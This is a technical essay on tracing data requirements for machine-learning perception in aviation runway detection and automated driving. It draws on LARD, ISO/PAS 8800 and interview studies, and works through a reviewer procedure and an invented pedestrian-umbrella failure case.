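The evidence for REP-8 depends on pairs of real and synthetic images. Cappi and colleagues show a real landing image beside synthetic images of the same view and note how similar the surroundings look. A team can turn this comparison into a test by recording the aircraft's position and attitude during real approaches, rendering the same views, and running the detector on both sets of images. If the detector finds the runway in a synthetic image but not in the matching real one, the difference must come from the camera, the light or something else the rendering omits, because the geometry is the same.

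LARD's real footage does not allow this, because the videos come without the camera's settings or the aircraft's position. The footage also covers only 36 airports. Even if a detector found the runway in all 103 original pictures, the zero-failure formula, applied to the number of airports, would give an upper limit on the miss rate of about 8 percent.

### What detectors achieved

Dario and colleagues trained a small detector, YOLOv5-n, on images inside the cone and tested it on the 2,212 synthetic test images, all of runways it had not trained on. It found 78.1 percent of the runways, and 86.9 percent of its detections were correct. Dario and colleagues report errors in 20.2 percent of the images. This does not quite fit the detection rate, because each image contains one runway, so missing 21.9 percent of the runways should produce errors in at least 21.9 percent of the images.

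They also tested a monitor that rejects an image when the aircraft's position or attitude is outside the cone. It rejected 20.5 percent of LARD's synthetic test images, which are therefore outside the ODD. The detector's error rate, calculated from their results, was 22 percent on the rejected images and 20 percent on the others, so the cone's edges poorly predict where this detector fails. Miss rates by distance and sideways angle might predict this better.

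Training on images just outside the cone can help. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on runways within the ODD, and another on those plus runways slightly outside it. On the test images, the first found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways just outside the boundary, and the second found 7,808. But the second scored lower when evaluated only on runways inside the ODD, with a mean average precision of 0.627 against 0.697, because its extra detections counted as false alarms. To avoid this penalty, Bougacha and colleagues propose a score that includes whichever outside runways give the best result. That is reasonable for comparing models but unsuitable as safety evidence, because the set of correct answers then depends on the detector's output.

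Extra detections matter most where runways are parallel. The cone extends 314 metres to each side at 6,000 metres, so an aircraft lined up with one runway is also inside the cone of a parallel runway 300 metres away, and a detector that reports both is correct. Cappi and colleagues restricted the ODD to one runway at a time because a detector can hardly identify the intended runway without help. *LARD 2.0* drops this restriction because airports with two or more runways handle 80 percent of commercial traffic. Its data requirements should therefore include a label for the intended runway, and another part of the system has to supply that information in flight.

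All these results come from synthetic images. Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven detectors on different combinations of the five sources. The one trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others, while the one trained on every source had the best average. This is good evidence that one simulator doesn't provide varied enough training data, but a detector that works on all five sources may still fail on a real camera's glare or a dirty window.

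*Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025) reports that detectors trained only on simulated images usually perform worse in real conditions. For example, the runway detector YOLO-RWY, tested on LARD, has an average precision of 0.760 on synthetic images, 0.611 on ordinary real ones and 0.413 on difficult real ones. Realism may not explain the whole drop, because the real images also differ in camera position, image shape and labelling method. On the difficult images, the conditions themselves probably cause some of the loss. The paired test in REP-8 would separate these causes.

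### How the aviation method differs from AMLAS and SOTIF

AMLAS works from a hazard down to the data, as the SMIRK team did from ghost braking. The published runway example instead works from the ODD down to image parameters, which gives it precise ranges from the start, where Gauerhof and colleagues could write only "sufficient". But Cappi and colleagues leave the detector's required performance out of scope, so they set no limit on how many runways it may miss. Without that limit, a team can state which distances the data must cover but cannot calculate *N*. EASA's full process connects the learned component to the system's safety assessment, and a real project would need to make that connection.

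The two methods can also differ on proportions. Under AMLAS, the data should be balanced, while under the aviation definition, each parameter should follow a specified distribution. That distribution can be even, however, if the team weights the test results by real-world frequencies, as in the road examples.

SOTIF analysis starts from conditions that cause trouble. The nearest equivalent in Cappi and colleagues' work is a set of lists of what a detector should and should not rely on. Runway markings and shape are fundamental, a control tower or tyre marks can support a detection, and the colour of surrounding vegetation should not matter. A fourth list contains evidence that a detection is false, such as cars and traffic signs, because a motorway can resemble a runway from far away. Every image in LARD's synthetic test set contains a runway, so the test cannot show how often the detector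 reports one where there is none. The fourth list implies that the data should also include approaches towards motorways, canals and empty ground. A SOTIF analysis of false guidance would probably have identified this requirement early.

Aviation guidance puts more weight on tracing in both directions between the ODD and the data. Engineers check that the data cover each part of the ODD and that each image belongs in it. The second check exposed the 4,344 training images outside LARD's cone. Rabe (2026), in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, proposes to automate both checks by describing the ODD as a set of scenarios and assigning each data point to the scenarios it illustrates. Scenarios with too few points need more data, and the team can remove points that fit no scenario, although the results of Bougacha and colleagues suggest keeping images just outside the boundary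 for training. Rabe has not yet evaluated the method. His complaint that current standards lack explicit support for managing datasets is fair for ISO 21448, but ISO/PAS 8800 now provides much of that support for road vehicles.

The restriction to clear daylight changes the ODD to fit the available data, and Cappi and colleagues say that such changes must be negotiated with the system's designers. The aircraft then has to recognise when conditions are no longer clear. LARD does not record the weather, so Dario and colleagues could not check conditions directly. They tried a monitor that rejects images whose brightness, colour saturation, detail or number of edges is unusual compared with the training data. In the heaviest artificial fog, the monitor stopped nearly all the detector's errors but rejected about 95 percent of the images. In the lightest fog, it rejected 40 percent, and 15 percent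 of all the images still reached the landing system with a wrong result.

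## Reviewing the trace and keeping it current

When researchers revised LARD's approach cone in 2026, any data requirement that quoted the 2023 ranges stopped matching the new ODD. Such mismatches are easy to miss because different people write the worksheet rows, collect the images and run the tests, often months apart. A reviewer who did not write the worksheet should check the trace before each release. Between releases, engineers should reopen parts of it whenever the vehicle, the data or the roads change.

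### A procedure for the reviewer

The steps below would have caught most of the mistakes in the earlier examples.

1. Take the most severe rows and find what controls each one. This may be a data requirement or something else, such as a second sensor or a narrower ODD. A row without any control stays open, and whoever approves the release has to know about it.
2. For each requirement, invent a dataset that meets it and still has the defect described in the row. If this is easy, the requirement is too weak.
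3. Follow each number back to a performance limit and a calculation. If the number was a guess, the trace should record that.
4. Check that the evidence comes from the condition in the row. A row about half-hidden people needs a miss rate for half-hidden people, measured on verification data that nobody has used for training. A good average score cannot close it.
5. Work backwards from each requirement to a row. If there is no row, either the requirement is unnecessary or somebody forgot to write down the defect behind it.
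6. Compare dates. If engineers wrote a row after the data collection had finished, they may have described the data they had instead of the data the vehicle needs.
7. Open a sample of the images and labels, since a count can be correct even when the images are not what the team thinks they are.

### Three sample requirements under review

In their dataset paper, revised in April 2026, Abbaspour and colleagues use three sample requirements to illustrate ways of checking a dataset. They do not present the requirements as a full specification. The last column of the table applies step 2 of the procedure.

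| Sample requirement | Their checks | A defective dataset that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| The real-world test data include at least 2,200 frames | Reviewers examine the wording and its links to higher-level requirements | 49 clips of 45 frames each, all from sunny days |
| The training and validation data consist of at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated | Datasets of 11,000, 12,500 and 15,000 images pass. Datasets of 9,000, 7,500 and 5,000 fail, as does one of 11,000 with only 9,500 annotated | 11,000 annotated photographs without a single night scene |
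| The pedestrian samples are at most 70 percent hidden | Values of 69.8, 69.9 and 70.0 percent pass. Values of 70.1 and 70.2 fail, as does a 70.0 that somebody measured wrongly | Photographs in which every pedestrian is in full view |

The checks on the 10,000 images use equivalence classes, a software testing technique in which testers group possible inputs that should get the same result, then try a few from each group. The checks on occlusion use boundary values, which lie at a limit and just on either side of it.

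The thirteen values in these two sets of checks are hypothetical, so they test the rule that accepts or rejects data but provide no evidence about any real dataset. Testing the rule is worthwhile, because a program that wrongly accepts unannotated images would undermine every later step. But the image counts are all at least 1,000 away from the limit, so a program that mistakenly used a limit of 9,500 images would still give the right answer in all seven cases.

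The occlusion requirement has a more serious weakness. Its maximum excludes people who are too hidden to label reliably, but it doesn't require the data to include anyone who is partly hidden. A dataset of only fully visible pedestrians passes, and a detector trained on it may miss a child stepping out between parked cars. To prevent this, the requirement would also need a minimum number of encounters in each band of occlusion up to 70 percent.

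Abbaspour and colleagues say that reviewers should check whether a requirement is unambiguous, singular, feasible and verifiable, among other things. In their worked example, the reviewers confirm that the 10,000-image requirement is unambiguous and singular. However, the requirement combines two demands, a count and full annotation, and doesn't specify whether the training and validation data need 10,000 images each or in total.

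The counts also lack a derivation. In the worked case, reviewers must ensure that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD, but the case gives no permitted miss rate, confidence level or list of conditions from which to calculate that number. The miss-rate limit that the 2,200 frames could support depends on how many different pedestrians they show. If each frame showed a different pedestrian and the detector found them all, the zero-failure formula would support a limit as low as 0.14 percent. If the frames came from 49 clips that each followed one person, the same perfect result would support a limit no lower than 5.9 percent.

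Part of the difficulty arises upstream of the dataset. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that this assumption fails for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over.

Abbaspour and colleagues also describe error guessing, in which experienced engineers predict likely errors. Their example is a detector that mistakes shadows for obstacles, which could make a car brake unnecessarily. Their worked case instead concerns pedestrians hidden by harsh lighting, which could make a car fail to brake. The two defects have different hazards, so they need separate rows. Neither leads to a numbered requirement, although the team adds simulated shadow scenes to the test data. Under step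 5, a reviewer would ask which requirement the new scenes are evidence for.

### Why practitioners struggle to set the numbers

Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, in *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, interviewed 19 practitioners from five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. Seventeen discussed breaking requirements down into smaller ones. They could often link what a function must do to the accuracy the system needs, but found it harder to derive requirements for the data and its annotation from that accuracy. One explained that how precise the labels must be depends on how the software uses them, so developers have to translate the requirement again, and "it is easy for things to get lost somewhere." Another could measure the sharpness of an image but said its effect on a learned algorithm was "not at all linear".

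Seven of the 19 raised traceability. When a system misses a performance target, engineers struggle to identify the module responsible, and sometimes each module works but the combination does not. Some clients also set clear annotation accuracy targets that their own images make impossible to meet.

*Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), which appears to use the same interviews, reports that companies have no coherent way to measure how varied their data are. It also describes a misleading focus on the quantity and precision of labels instead of their consistency. This may be why requirements such as "10,000 images" are attractive, since images are easy to count.

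More recent interviews suggest that these problems have persisted. In *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) appear to draw on the same 20 interviewees as in their study of labelling errors. Participants described labelling rules that changed mid-project, often without updated documents or training. One team had to add a new property and send finished batches back for correction. In some projects, it was unclear whether a construction worker counted as a pedestrian. One participant estimated that repairing errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labelling properly at the start. The companies commonly keep their rules under version control, so the difficulty seems to lie more in getting changes to the annotators than in recording them.

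The best evidence on ISO/PAS 8800 is a master's thesis, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026), based on interviews with 12 people about current practice and another six about tools for following the specification. Some individuals had read the specification, but their organisations largely had no formal process for applying it. It is voluntary, and companies expect its requirements to change, so early adopters may have to redo their work. Participants also said it fits poorly with fast software development, in which programmers write a function and the safety group analyses the hazards afterwards.

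The first 12 interviewees averaged 21 years in the industry, but two thirds worked in Sweden, and many knew the specification only in general terms. The thesis is therefore reasonable evidence that formal use was rare among the people interviewed, but it cannot show whether the specification makes detectors safer.

### What reopens a row

A trace that was right at release can become wrong even if nobody edits it. Abbaspour and colleagues note in their paper on safety evaluation frameworks that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving safety requirements partly from weaknesses that appear during operation. The table lists such weaknesses and other common reasons to reopen a row, with the car at the pedestrian crossing as the example.

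| Change | Example | What to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| Field failure | The car does not slow for somebody on a crossing | Any row that covers the condition, or a new row if none does |
| New camera | A single lens replaces the stereo pair | LAB-2, since loose boxes now affect the distance estimate; the rows for resolution and mounting height |
| Wider ODD | The top speed rises from 60 to 80 km/h | COV-2, since the car has to decide at 78 metres instead of 50 |
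| Changed labelling rule | People on scooters now count as pedestrians | The labels for both development and verification data, and every miss rate that depends on them |
| Retrained detector | The team adds images from the last winter | All test results, and the limit on missing labels, which depends on the measured miss rate |

After retraining, a count of encounters or an audit of labels is still correct because it describes the data, but a miss rate applies only to the version of the detector that was tested. Abbaspour and colleagues warn that retraining can unpredictably affect properties that engineers have already verified, so a team that retrains to improve performance in rain has to repeat the night tests too.

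Changing a labelling rule can do more harm than keeping it if the team applies the change only to new images. Suppose annotators have finished 60 percent of the development images when the team decides that people on scooters need labels. Only 40 percent of the scooter riders will then be labelled. As with the inconsistent rule for half-hidden people, a detector trained on this mixture may report no scooter riders. The team should relabel the old batch or leave its scooter riders out of training. Each label should record which version of the rule applied to it, so that engineers can find the old labels.

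Some changes happen without anyone deciding on them, such as when new kinds of vehicle or clothing appear on the streets. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest comparing features of live images with those of a reference set, watching for changes in the detector's confidence, and flagging inputs unlike the training data. These signals are available immediately because they need no labels, but they do not identify the cause. The team still has to look at the flagged images, label some and measure the miss rate.

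### Following one field failure back to the data

The following failure and its numbers are invented. The self-driving car from the crossing example is travelling at 48 km/h in the rain with a supervisor on board. A woman on the crossing has tilted her umbrella into the wind, hiding her head and chest. The car does not slow down, so the supervisor brakes.

The engineers start by checking which component failed. When they run the released detector on the recording, it does not detect the woman until she is 20 metres away. With the braking rate and 1.5-second allowance used earlier, the car needs about 36 metres to stop from 48 km/h, so the detection came too late.

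Next they look for a row that should have prevented this. They find one for half-hidden pedestrians, which requires at least 200 development encounters with people more than half hidden. The data contain 230, so the requirement was met. But when the engineers open the images, they find that parked cars or hedges hide the person's legs in 226 encounters, and an umbrella hides the head in only four. The requirement didn't specify which half should be hidden. The verification data contain no low umbrellas, so the test could not reveal the gap.

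The engineers then search all the rainy images and find seven more people under low umbrellas, none of them labelled. The labelling rules told annotators to start each box at the top of the head, and some annotators had skipped people whose heads they could not see. This is a separate labelling defect, so the engineers give it its own row. They also have to tell the annotators about it. Saeeda and colleagues identify the lack of such feedback as one of 18 recurring problems in their study of labelling errors, since annotators who never hear about a mistake repeat it.

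The new coverage row looks like this:

| Field | Low umbrellas |
|---|---|
| Identifier | COV-9 |
| Pipeline step | Collect data requests |
| Defect | Development data contain only four labelled pedestrians whose head and chest are behind an umbrella |
| Condition | Somebody holds an umbrella low while crossing in wind and rain |
| Effect on the detector | Reports the person only at short range |
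| Effect on the vehicle | Brakes too late to stop |
| Severity | 10 |
| How it would be noticed | A separate miss rate for people whose upper body is hidden |
| Data requirement | Development data contain at least *N* encounters in which something hides the head and chest; verification data contain at least 93, with different people and streets |
| Evidence | Count of encounters by hidden body part; no more than one miss in the 93 verification encounters |

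The 93 encounters with one permitted miss support the 5 percent limit used in earlier examples. The defect field mentions umbrellas, but the requirement covers anything that hides the upper body, because a large parcel or a pram hood could cause the same failure.

Collecting the new data may take months, so the row needs another control until then. Limiting the car to 30 km/h in the rain would cut its stopping distance to about 19 metres, just inside the 20 metres at which the detector found the woman. But the 20-metre figure comes from one recording, and the detector might find the next person later or not at all. Keeping the car off the road in rain is safer until the team has more evidence.

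#### Why the failure cannot serve as its own test

After retraining, the engineers will run the new detector on the original recording. If it still detects the woman too late, the retraining has not worked, but if it detects her in time, they have learned little, particularly if the recording was in the training data.

The same problem can affect the larger test. Suppose the retrained detector misses 12 of the 93 people, and the team adds those 93 encounters to the development data and trains again. The detector now finds all 93 and seems to pass easily. But if it still misses 10 percent of people it has never trained on, it would pass a test with 93 new encounters only about once in 1,600 tries.

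Repeated testing on the same verification data makes a pass weaker evidence, even if the team never trains on those data. For example, a team might train five versions in turn, each with a true miss rate of exactly 5 percent, and release the first one that passes. Each version has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be about 23 percent. The trace should therefore record every test on a set of encounters, including failed tests, and every detector version trained on them, so that a reviewer can see when the team needs new encounters.

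Operators of large fleets automate part of this work. Abbaspour and colleagues describe how Waymo uses a "critic" model to flag poor driving in more than 100 million autonomous miles, then feeds these cases into a simulator for further training. Companies that automate the loop therefore need a rule that assigns some cases, or whole streets, to verification before any training.

### Whether a complete trace creates false confidence

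Critics can argue that this record-keeping makes an unsafe detector look safe. The trace contains only the defects that somebody thought of, so a detector can still be unsafe on the road when 100 percent of the rows are closed. Before the umbrella incident, the row for half-hidden pedestrians was closed, with a requirement, a count and a passing test.

Some of the practitioners interviewed by Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld have similar doubts. One warned that without a safety culture, the work becomes showing "on paper" that a company follows a standard. Another distinguished complying with ISO 26262 from making cars safe, and said that a comprehensive FMEA of software is impossible because software can have "millions of failure modes". A participant who had considered using AI for hazard analysis worried that the result would read well and still be technically wrong. AI tools strengthen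 the objection because they can now fill in a worksheet faster than anybody can check it.

A survey by Abbaspour and colleagues also shows that an engineer can trace where a dataset's images came from without knowing whether they suit the car. They graded the published evidence for each ISO/PAS 8800 property as explicit, partial or absent. Three well-known driving datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, all had explicit evidence of traceability and verifiability, but none had explicit evidence of accuracy, completeness or representativeness.

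The best reply is that the trace gives people a way to find gaps that already existed. In the umbrella example, the engineers discovered within a few steps that people hidden by parked cars had filled a requirement meant to cover all kinds of hidden people. Without the trace, they might have added the recording to the training data, seen the detector succeed on it and stopped there. Outsiders can use a trace too, as the recalculated miss rate for SMIRK's construction worker showed.

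This reply holds only if somebody uses the trace to look for mistakes. A company that uses it mainly to satisfy an auditor may be worse off, because the paperwork takes up time that engineers could spend looking at images. None of these interview studies compared detectors from teams with and without a trace, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

A team can measure how reliable its checks are by planting defects in a copy of the dataset. One engineer, without telling the reviewers, removes a condition, shifts some boxes or moves a few drives from the verification data into the development data. Suppose the reviewers find 14 of 20 planted defects, or 70 percent, and the same checks have found 35 real ones. The real total is then probably around 50, which leaves about 15 undiscovered. This estimate is likely to be too low, because somebody had to think of the planted defects,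 and the remaining real ones may be ones nobody has imagined. The release report should give this estimate next to the number of closed rows.
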